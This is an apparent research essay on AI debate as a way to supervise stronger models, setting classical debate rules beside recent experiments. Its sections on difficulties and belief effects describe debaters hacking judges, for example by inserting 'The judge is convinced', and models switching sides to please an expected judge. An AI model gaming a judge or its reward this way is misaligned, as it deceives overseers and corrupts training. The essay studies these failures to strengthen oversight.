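# What classical rules of debate offer to AI debate: judges, burdens of proof, fixed roles, grounds of defeat and closing verdicts

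## What is AI debate, where does it fail, and which classical rules might help?

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer without help. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that each debater would point out the other's errors, so that the judge could recognise errors they could not have found alone.

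Formal debate is much older than AI debate. Greek philosophers, Indian logicians, Muslim theologians and jurists, the masters of medieval European universities and Tibetan monks all drew up rules about who must prove what, which faults lose a debate and who has the last word. They had to deal with opponents who argued to win and cared little for the truth, which is also a central worry about AI debate. There seems to be no comprehensive study of whether their rules would help AI debate.

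### A debate about a code change

Suppose developers want to train an AI system to write large software changes, like the "pull requests" that programmers submit to colleagues for review. An expert would need a long time to read every change in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate could replace that reading. One system, the proposer, writes the change, and another, the critic, looks for faults in it.

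1. The proposer submits the change and claims that it works.
2. The critic claims that one function in it returns a wrong value on a certain input.
3. The proposer traces the function through on that input and argues that the value is right.
4. The critic picks out one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), and claims that the library does not behave as the proposer has described.
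5. The proposer cites the library's documentation.
6. The critic replies that the software runs on a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.
7. The judge looks up which version is installed and gives the verdict.

The judge has checked one narrow fact and need not understand the rest of the change. The judge can draw a conclusion about the whole change from that fact only because the critic had every reason to choose its best objection. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments about a question as a tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks the branch that serves it best, so the outcome at the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree. If the critic is weak, the proposer may win only because the critic looked in the wrong place.

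The 2018 protocol is more symmetrical than the code example. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. Neither side has to lie, since both may give the same answer. However, a debater that switches from one line of argument to another admits defeat.

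The verdict can serve as a training reward, positive for the winner and negative for the loser, so that over many debates both systems learn to do whatever wins. Because human judges are expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, developers can use the proposer's answer without holding a debate. A verdict can also settle a single decision, such as whether to accept a code change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that endorsing a bad change does more harm in training than rejecting a good one, because it rewards the proposer for faulty work, whereas a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward.

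The theory assumes a judge weaker than the debaters because that is when supervisors need help. A person can train a system on a simple task by demonstrating it. On a harder task, the person may still recognise good work. On still harder tasks, the flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, so someone else has to point them out. Those objections may contain flaws that also need pointing out, and so on. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

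### The claim of 2018

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, but they also give a mathematical reason for optimism.

We can model the human judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If H answers alone, by computing H(q), it can settle only the questions in the class P. If one system supplies a proof x for H to check, H can settle questions in the class NP, where the answer is yes exactly when there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent then replies with y, the first debater wins if some statement x survives every reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially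 with the length of the question, debate with optimal play reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes lie below 2ⁿ, which the judge could never count, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob again picks a part, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and test whether that number is prime.

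Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call too strong an assumption. It also assumes that the judge carries out H without error. Much of the later trouble with debate comes from these two assumptions.

The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two debaters who saw the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't have to. (With four pixels, the figures were 48.2%,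 85.2% and 59.7%.) The smaller gain is the fairer measure of what debate added, because naming the false digit left the judge with two options instead of ten. Still, requiring the liar to commit in advance made lying succeed much less often.

### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

The first tests in natural language went badly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right and the wrong answer to questions about long stories. They then gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to pick an answer, during which the workers could look at the story. The workers did best when they saw short extracts chosen by the writers, without the arguments. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit.

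*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, in case the earlier arguments had failed because neither side replied to the other. It also used better judges and gave them up to five minutes with the story. Under the milder of two incentives to abstain when unsure, debate still did not make judges more accurate. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

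*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive result on a realistic task, with a different set-up. The judges could see only short, verified quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The paper also introduced consultancy, a comparison that later work has adopted, in which a single expert argues for one answer before the judge and has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong one. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

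Their analysis of the errors found that in 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the session too early, sometimes just after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant had withheld the relevant evidence. When GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy did equally well.

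In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues kept the hidden story and used large language models (LLMs) as debaters, with three rounds of argument and a tool that marked genuine quotations. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%. Khan and colleagues then selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, regardless of truth. This raised the judges' accuracy in debate, because persuasiveness helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one. It lowered accuracy in consultancy. These results are the best experimental support from the period for the 2018 claim, although they cover only one kind of task.

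However, debaters in the hidden-story tests could quote from a text the judge had never seen, so debate may have helped by supplying information rather than by helping the judge to reason. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate again beat consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, the gains from debate were small or absent when the judge could see all the relevant material.

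The code change belongs to this less favourable class, because nothing in it is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested that situation on programming problems and visual puzzles, with a critic free to agree or disagree with the proposer. Debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers equally, and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate had no effect, the judge took the critic's disagreement as testimony and checked less than before. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but their explanation fits earlier results fairly well.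 If it is right, debate's success depends on how the judge treats the critic's claims.

### Three difficulties

Dishonest strategies let a debater defend a false claim without answering the objections to it, for example by evasion, ambiguity or a change of story. In the code example, a proposer who is losing the argument about the library version might reply that its claim had been about a different function all along. Even in a game as simple as the digit experiment, the liar did much better when it could leave its claim open.

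An obfuscated argument is an argument known or suspected to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. The proposer might defend the code change with several hundred small claims about how its parts interact, one of which is false, while neither system can work out which. Knowing that a flaw exists does not then help the critic, who has to name it to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose of their own accord in earlier experiments. (The consultants who kept evidence from the judge in 2023 were doing something simpler, since an opponent who had read the story could have produced the missing passage.)

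Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. For example, a critic with no sound objection to a correct code change might still win by overwhelming the judge with confident technical jargon. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI judge's verdicts as the training reward, a system that argued without an opponent learned the cruder methods of impersonating other participants and inserting remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Theoretical work cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

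These difficulties overlap but need different remedies. An honest opponent can expose an evasion, and a judge with a suitable rule can then punish it. If the argument is obfuscated, the opponent has no definite flaw to point to. With judge hacking, the opponent may answer well and still lose, because exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) stresses this limit.

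### Five traditions of debate

**Greek.** In the fourth century BCE, Aristotle's *Topics* and *Sophistical Refutations* codified a kind of debate that had grown up in Athens, where citizens settled political and legal questions by public argument. A questioner tried to lead an answerer into contradicting their own thesis, and the answerer had to remain unrefuted for a fixed time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argumentation in the history of philosophy*. Plato preferred such exchanges to long speeches, which he thought aimed at persuasion and neglected the truth.

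Rulers in classical India encouraged debates between sages of rival schools, mostly about religion and the sources of knowledge. The best-known debate manual, the *Nyāya-sūtra* of the Nyāya school of logicians, was circulating widely by about 150 CE. It taught students how to argue honestly and how to recognise dishonest opponents' tricks.

**Islamic** theologians wrote full theories of disputation from around 900. The later discipline of munāẓara took shape from about 1300 and became a standard subject in madrasas (Islamic colleges). Under its rules, a claimant had to support a thesis and a questioner tested it. Its stated purpose was to reveal the truth, and Ibn Haldun University's *Introduction to Munazara* emphasises that it required good conduct as well as good logic.

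**Latin scholastic** disputation flourished in Europe from the twelfth century, especially in the new universities, as a method of teaching and research. Participants argued for and against a statement, using reason and authority. The presiding master then settled the question in a closing ruling, the *determinatio* or determination.

Tibetan monks inherited the logic of the Indian Buddhists and made debate a regular part of monastic study from about the twelfth century. A standing challenger questions a seated defender. Monasteries still use these debates to train monks and test their understanding of doctrine.

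The Nyāya school also sorted debates by purpose, which is useful for thinking about AI. In vāda, or discussion, two parties take up a thesis and its opposite, argue only by accepted means of knowledge and sound reasoning, and stop when one of them has reached certainty. In jalpa, or disputation, the parties also defend opposing theses, but they want to win and may use tricks to do so. In vitaṇḍā, the challenger attacks a thesis without defending one of his own. *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* (2021), a study of early Nyāya theory, explains that the school treated vitaṇḍā as a kind of jalpa, and so as a contest in which any tactic is allowed. But the ninth-century philosopher Jayanta Bhaṭṭa held that attacking a thesis already implies a contrary one, and at least one early member of the school, Sānātani, accepted that a debate with an unstated counter-thesis could serve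 the truth.

AI debate fits none of these headings neatly. Its designers want what vāda delivers, but its zero-sum reward gives the debaters the motives of jalpa. A critic who attacks a code change without offering a better one has the formal position of the challenger in vitaṇḍā. This comparison is inferred from the definitions and is not drawn in the works on AI debate, but it helps identify the risky assumption in the 2018 proposal, that competition for victory can serve the same purpose as a shared search for truth. *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* argues that rivals can pursue the truth together, provided that both accept rational rules for the contest. Jayanta wrote a play in which a Buddhist and his Brahmanical opponent do so before an audience.

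### Five devices to test

Five devices from these traditions might be relevant to the difficulties of AI debate. The pairings in the table are hypotheses to be tested, inferred from the classical rules.

| Device | Difficulty it might address | How it might work on the code change |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | Judge hacking | The judge has no stake in either system and decides by the claims in dispute, not by the manner of the debaters |
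| Burden of proof | Obfuscated arguments | If nobody can show whether the several hundred small claims hold, the change counts as unproved and the proposer loses |
| Fixed roles | Dishonest strategies | The proposer must defend the claim it first made, and the critic must test that claim and no other |
| Grounds of defeat (listed faults that lose the debate) | Dishonest strategies, and some judge hacking | A proposer who changes the subject, or a critic who twists its words, loses for that reason alone |
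| Closing determination | Judge hacking | The judge must answer the losing side's arguments in writing, so that others can see what decided the case |

Some modern protocols already use similar ideas. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the side that doubts an argument wins if neither side can locate a flaw, which resembles a burden of proof on the defender. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure for a person deciding whether to accept a single model's claim. The claim is rejected by default if the evidence is still insufficient when the permitted rounds run out. Both protocols come from the mathematical theory of proofs in which a weak verifier checks a strong prover's claims. They suggest that a burden-of-proof rule is workable, but they are not evidence that the classical versions would work.

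Classical rules may not transfer easily to AI debate, for two reasons. First, the master who decided a scholastic question was normally more learned than the students who had argued it, and his authority rested on that, whereas the judge in AI debate is assumed to be less capable than the debaters. A rule that relies on the judge's superior knowledge may therefore fail in the very cases where AI debate needs it. Second, a human disputant met a given rule in a limited number of debates and had a reputation to protect. AI systems trained on verdicts may go through a very large number of debates, with a reward for every win, and could learn to exploit any gap between what a rule punishes and what it was meant to punish.

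## Should the two debaters have different tasks?

In the 2018 version of AI debate, each system states an answer, defends it and attacks the other's. Most classical rules split this work: one side upheld a thesis, the other tested it, and neither could take over the other's task. Some recent AI protocols similarly divide the work between a proposer and a critic. Experiments on these protocols give some evidence about whether the division helps, but nobody seems to have tested the classical rules themselves.

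### How the traditions divided the work

In the contests described in Aristotle's *Topics* VIII, the questioner first got a thesis from the answerer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the thesis had to be something a person can affirm or deny, so the questioner could not open with "What is knowledge?" The questioner then asked the answerer to accept premises one at a time, and tried to derive from them either the contradictory of the thesis or an absurdity. An answerer who lost still had to make clear that the thesis, not the defence, was at fault.

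The questioner could use only premises that the answerer had granted. This rule would suit a judge who knows little about the subject, because the judge can recognise that two statements contradict each other without knowing which is false.

In Tibetan debate, the seated defender answers for a position and may only accept a statement, ask for the reason, deny that the reason is true, or deny that the conclusion follows from it. The standing challenger draws consequences from what the defender has accepted and has no thesis to defend. He may therefore argue from premises he rejects, as long as the defender accepts them. The Nyāya school mostly distrusted challengers who had no thesis to defend, but in Tibetan monasteries this is the challenger's normal role, and monks practise both roles.

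Medieval students of logic trained with an exercise called *obligationes*. The opponent put forward a statement, usually a false one, and the respondent agreed to uphold it. The opponent then proposed further statements one at a time. Under the rules Walter Burley set out in the early fourteenth century, the respondent had to grant whatever followed from the answers already given, deny whatever conflicted with them, and answer everything else according to the facts. A respondent who gave contradictory answers lost.

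Suppose a respondent in Paris has to uphold "You are in Rome". The opponent proposes "You are not in Rome, or you are a bishop". The respondent must grant this, because nothing granted so far settles it and it is true of someone in Paris. Together with "You are in Rome", it entails "You are a bishop" (p and (¬p ∨ q) entail q), so the respondent must grant that too. The opponent can use the same method to make even a respondent who makes no mistakes grant any falsehood that is compatible with the first one.

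The exercise tested consistency, but a person can be perfectly consistent about something false. So could an AI proposer whose only task was to avoid contradiction. The verdict in the debate about the code change was informative because the judge finally looked up which version of the library was installed, a fact that neither debater controlled.

### An exchange under the munāẓara rules

Munāẓara had the most detailed rules for the challenger. Once the claimant had offered a proof, the challenger had three moves: ask for proof of a premise, show that the proof as a whole must be faulty, or argue for the contrary of the thesis.

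A proposer has written a function that reads dates. The proposer argues that the function passes every test in the project's test suite, that any function that passes every test is correct, and that this function is therefore correct.

**Asking for proof.** The critic asks the proposer to prove that any function which passes every test is correct. The critic may give a reason for its doubt, such as that the tests might not include a leap year, but it does not have to prove that reason. The proposer must then either support the premise, perhaps by showing that the tests cover every kind of date, or find a different argument.

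**Showing that the proof fails.** The critic points out that last month's version passed the same tests and then crashed on 29 February. The proposer's argument would also prove that version correct, so it must be unsound. The critic has to show that the earlier version passed and crashed, but doesn't have to say which premise is false. This could help against an obfuscated argument.

**Arguing for the contrary.** The critic offers its own argument against the proposer's conclusion instead of attacking the proposer's argument. For example, it argues that the function is incorrect because it returns 1 March 2028 when given 29 February 2028. The critic has now made a claim, so the roles reverse while the two sides discuss it, and the proposer may ask for proof that the function returns 1 March.

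The questioner may not usurp the claimant's task of proving the claim. The critic would do this here if the proposer had merely asserted that passing the tests guarantees correctness, and the critic tried to prove the opposite instead of asking for proof. The discussion would then turn to the critic's proof, and the proposer might never have to defend its own premise.

### From assigned answers to proposer and critic

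In many AI debate experiments, including those of Khan and colleagues, researchers assigned one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one. This gives every answer an opponent and lets researchers measure how often the right answer wins. It also resembles the *obligationes*, because one side must uphold a falsehood it did not choose. However, the medieval respondent could succeed while doing so. An AI debater with the wrong answer wins only if the judge makes a mistake, so a system trained this way practises causing such mistakes.

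Elasky and colleagues used a different arrangement, which they call proposer-critic debate. The proposer writes its own solution and argues for it. The critic studies the solution, declares whether it agrees, and argues for that view. Neither may change position during the debate. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. If the critic agrees with the proposer, both can win when the solution is right, and both can lose when it is wrong.

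The critic therefore has a different task from the proposer, but it is not quite a classical challenger. A questioner in Aristotle's contests had to attack whatever thesis the answerer chose, while this critic may endorse it. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues published from the code tasks, the instructions even describe the exchange as a collaborative review. That brings it closer to vāda, the truth-seeking discussion of the Nyāya school, than to a contest for victory. (This comparison is an inference, since Elasky and colleagues do not discuss classical debate.)

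A good reason to let the critic agree is that the proposers' solutions were usually right, between 60% and 74% of the time in the five pairings of models tested. A critic with a duty to oppose would have spent most of its debates attacking correct work.

### Five pairings of debaters and judge

The code tasks were 976 problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competitive programming problems with hidden tests. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In each pairing the same model served as proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. After the proposer wrote its solution, the debaters spoke in two rounds, and neither saw the other's statement for a round before giving its own.

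Elasky and colleagues compared these debates with a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic. Unlike the older form of consultancy, this one never requires the consultant to defend an answer it judges to be wrong.

The judges' score, macro-F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that were right and R is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identified. Judges who approve everything score low on this measure. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

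| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Right verdicts in which the judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
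| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen models, the judge approved a wrong solution in 16.0% of all cases after consultancy and 8.7% after debate. The figure fell from 18.3% to 8.3% with the Gemini models and from 27.7% to 18.5% with the Opus models. Rejections of correct solutions hardly changed. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections.

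The first of Elasky and colleagues' two conditions for a gain is that the critic assesses solutions better than the judge does. It isn't enough for the debater model to be better at assessing solutions than at producing them, which was true in all five pairings. In the two pairings without a gain, the judge could assess the bare solution about as well as the critic could, so the critic's opinion didn't help.

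Another test supports this explanation. When the larger Qwen models debated before a judge their own size instead of a smaller one, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Scores after debate stayed almost the same, while scores after consultancy rose because the stronger judge needed less help. In the three pairings where debate worked, the judge's score also ended up within 3 points of the critic's. Debate raised a weaker judge to roughly the critic's level, and there was no sign that it raised the judge beyond that.

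In two of the published debates, the judge checks the critic's claims, as the second condition requires. In one, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of n linked nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total. The program refused totals below n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The judge worked this out itself, tried three nodes with a requested total of 3, and found that the program would build a tree with a total of 5. Without the critic, the same judge had checked only the examples in the problem and one trivial case, and had approved the program.

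In the other debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The correct answer was 1 and the program would print 4, although the critic said it would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. There was no such rule, but the judge approved the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

The figures for how often judges did their own checking come from an AI reviewer, whose labels Elasky and colleagues had not yet compared with those of human reviewers. Still, small differences in labelling could not explain the fall from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B. Dividing the roles evidently does not make the judge do its own checking.

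The critics that helped mostly used the third munāẓara move, offering a specific input or an inconsistency in a grid that the judge could test. The code judges' instructions encouraged this, because they allowed a judge to reject a program only for a concrete input that made it fail. A critic that only asked for proof could not have won under those instructions. The experiment suggests that a judge gets more help from a claim it can test than from a bare request for proof. Who should lose when nobody proves anything is a separate question, about the burden of proof.

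Specific objections can also be wrong. On the code tasks, critics rejected a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of cases, often after tracing its steps wrongly. One critic left out a line that updated a counter, concluded that the program would fail, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. On the puzzles, critics wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of solutions, perhaps because a false rule is easy to test against the worked examples. They more often agreed with a wrong solution, in 7% to 20% of cases, usually after accepting the proposer's description of the problem and checking only within that description.

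If these critics had been required to oppose every solution, they might have exposed some of the faults they missed, but the judge would have lost the information in their agreement. The Opus pairing shows how much that information can help. When the judge saw only the solutions, it rejected many correct ones. After it saw the critic's first statement, it approved correct solutions 33 percentage points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

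### How much of the gain comes from the division of tasks?

Another possible explanation is that two systems did more work than one. Elasky and colleagues tested this on code with two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the other's. With the larger Qwen models, the judge scored 2.1 points higher than with one consultant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the smaller Qwen models, it scored 5.6 points lower. A second system with the same task was therefore a poor substitute for a critic.

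This is probably the best available evidence that different tasks help, but it is not conclusive. The two consultants never attacked each other's solutions, whereas debaters in the 2018 protocol would. Elasky and colleagues did not compare their protocol with a debate in which each debater is assigned an answer, and they say that their two conditions do not carry over neatly to such debates. A direct comparison would need to keep the questions, models and judge the same and change only the roles.

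The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work and to check the work in detail. Without these passages, the gain with the larger Qwen models fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, again because the judge did better after consultancy. The passages had apparently led a fairly weak judge to reject correct programs when it had no critic. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more reliable figure for that pairing.

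The same group had done an earlier run on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks. When judges followed a debate, they approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The group blamed faulty tasks. A later audit found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, including tests that rejected programs matching the written description. This makes the explanation plausible, but only a new run on the corrected tasks could confirm it. Until then, the result is a reason to be cautious about using debate on tasks where people disagree about what counts as correct.

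The later exchanges added almost nothing. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the critic's first statement. With the larger Qwen models, the short version used about half as much text. With the smallest judge, the rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but the judge was no more accurate overall.

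This counts against a long sequence of moves and replies like that of munāẓara, at least for a single verdict on a problem that one counterexample can settle. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals help in training. A proposer that has to answer objections might write better solutions. Rebuttals could also matter more where an objection needs interpreting, as in law or research design, than where the judge can trace a program by hand.

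### Effects of role, order and belief

If the two sides have different tasks, one task may be easier. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates between ten language models on six policy motions. Each model argued for and against motions about equally often. A jury of six AI judges chose the opposition as the winner in 43 of the 60 debates (71.7%).

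Prasad and Nguyen could not explain this result and did not rely on the jury for their main findings, which concerned the models' overconfidence. The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates. Since policy motions have no known right answer, the opposition may simply have had the better case on some of them. The order of the speeches may also have mattered. The two sides wrote their speeches at the same time in each round, so the opposition could not tailor its speech to the other side's latest one. However, the instructions to the judges list the opposition's speech second in every round, including the last. If the judges read the speeches in that order, the experiment cannot separate the advantage of opposing a motion from that of coming last. (This is an inference from the instructions, and Prasad and Nguyen do not draw it.)

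There is separate evidence that speaking second helps. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions before an AI judge. In one format, the second debater saw the first debater's latest argument before replying and had the last word. The second debater won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The exception was the pairing of o3, by far the most persuasive model in the study, with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

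In the other format, the two debaters wrote each round simultaneously, so Carro and colleagues could show the judge the arguments in both orders and average the results. They could not do this with the first format, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers. The same problem arises under the munāẓara rules, and in any other debate where the challenger's task is to respond.

Carro and colleagues also studied how belief affects persuasiveness. They asked each model the same questions several times and in different wordings, kept only the questions on which every model's answers were stable, and treated the stable answer as the model's belief. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a protocol that makes one side defend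 an assigned falsehood would give honest debaters a useful advantage.

That conclusion is uncertain because the questions had no established answers. The judge also chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating. If the judge and the debaters shared opinions, as models with similar training might, a debater would do better on the side it believed simply because the judge already favoured that side. When a different model compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debaters may give more elaborate arguments when they argue against their beliefs, as people sometimes do when they lie.

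Another of their findings is a warning for proposer-critic debate. Before some debates, they described the judge to a model as someone likely to reject its belief, then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. A critic that is free to agree or disagree could do the same if its reward depended on the judge's approval, and might learn to predict the verdict instead of assessing the solution. Assigned positions prevent this, though they may have other disadvantages.

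### Do fixed roles build in a bias?

These results support the objection that if roles are fixed and judges favour one of them, the verdict will partly reflect who had which task. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In the policy debates, the side that opposed the motion had the advantage. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, judges mostly erred the other way, by approving wrong solutions. These approvals made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats.

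The two systems can swap roles between rounds of training, as Tibetan monks do in their own training. This makes the contest fair to the systems, because each benefits from the bias as often as it suffers from it, but it does not make the verdicts accurate.

Suppose an unbiased judge would approve 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, while a judge who leans towards the critic's objections would approve 60% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The second judge would reject 40% of correct solutions, compared with 20% for the unbiased judge, however often the systems swap roles.

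The bias may not matter much in training. A proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong solutions, which is 50 points with either judge. If p and q are the approval rates for correct and wrong solutions, and the bias lowers both by b, then (p − b) − (q − b) = p − q. The biased judge also errs on the safer side, because it approves fewer wrong solutions. Developers would hardly need to swap roles, as long as they compared each reward with the average for the same role.

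A bias does more damage when it affects correct and wrong solutions differently. For example, a judge who believes almost any objection might approve 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The difference between the two rates shrinks to 10 percentage points, so the proposer learns much less from each verdict. Swapping roles doesn't restore the difference, so a judge who checks the objections would be a better remedy.

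A stronger kind of swap would be to hold two debates on every question. Each system would write its own solution and criticise the other's, and the judge would compare how well the two solutions stood up to criticism. Any general preference the judge had for critics would then count equally against both solutions. But this takes twice as many debates, and it cannot help when both systems make the same mistake. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained their models on the verdicts, so their results cannot show how either kind of swap would work in practice.

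Swapping roles over many rounds doesn't help with a single decision, such as whether to accept one code change. Instead, developers would have to test the judge beforehand on changes they already know to be right or wrong, to see which role it favours and by how much. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar test on a small set of known cases, to find out whether the critic is better than the judge before anyone relies on the debate. Developers could use the same cases for both tests.

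## Who should have to prove what?

A burden of proof fixes in advance which side loses if the judge ends up unsure. Placing it on the proposer makes the proposer's task harder by design, whereas a judge who leans towards the critic does so by accident. Courts have developed the most detailed rules of this kind, but munāẓara had them too, and some AI protocols contain them under other names.

### Evidence, persuasion and standards

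"Burden of proof" can mean several things. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009), separate two legal duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence to make a point worth deciding. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, and a party who fails to do so loses on that point. The standard of proof is the degree of conviction required. It is low for production, where a "scintilla" of evidence may be enough. For persuasion it is usually "more probable than not" in civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones.

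Suppose a man sues a woman over a contract. He has to produce evidence that he made an offer and she accepted it, and he must eventually convince the court that this probably happened. She replies that she was insane when she accepted. Insanity is an exception to the rule that an offer and an acceptance make a contract, so she has both duties when it comes to proving insanity. The judge dismisses the point if she brings no evidence for it, and she still loses if the evidence on the two sides is equally strong.

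Criminal courts divide the duties differently. A man on trial for murder who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, since the prosecution can't anticipate every defence. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did not act in self-defence, so he is acquitted if the evidence is balanced.

The same choice arises in the debate about the code change, when the critic says that the software runs on a different version of the library. Under the contract rule, the critic would have to convince the judge of this. Under the murder rule, it would only need some evidence, such as a configuration file that names the other version, and the proposer would have to remove the doubt. (Prakken and Sartor discuss only law, so the application to AI is an inference.)

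They also describe a tactical burden, which falls on whichever party would lose if the argument stopped now. In the code debate, this burden changes sides at almost every step as each system answers the other. The burden of persuasion stays on the proposer, who has to show that the change works.

### Roman, Islamic and later rules

The Roman jurist Paulus, writing in the early third century, held that the person who asserts a claim must prove it, not the person who denies it. His rule survives in the *Digest*, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533.

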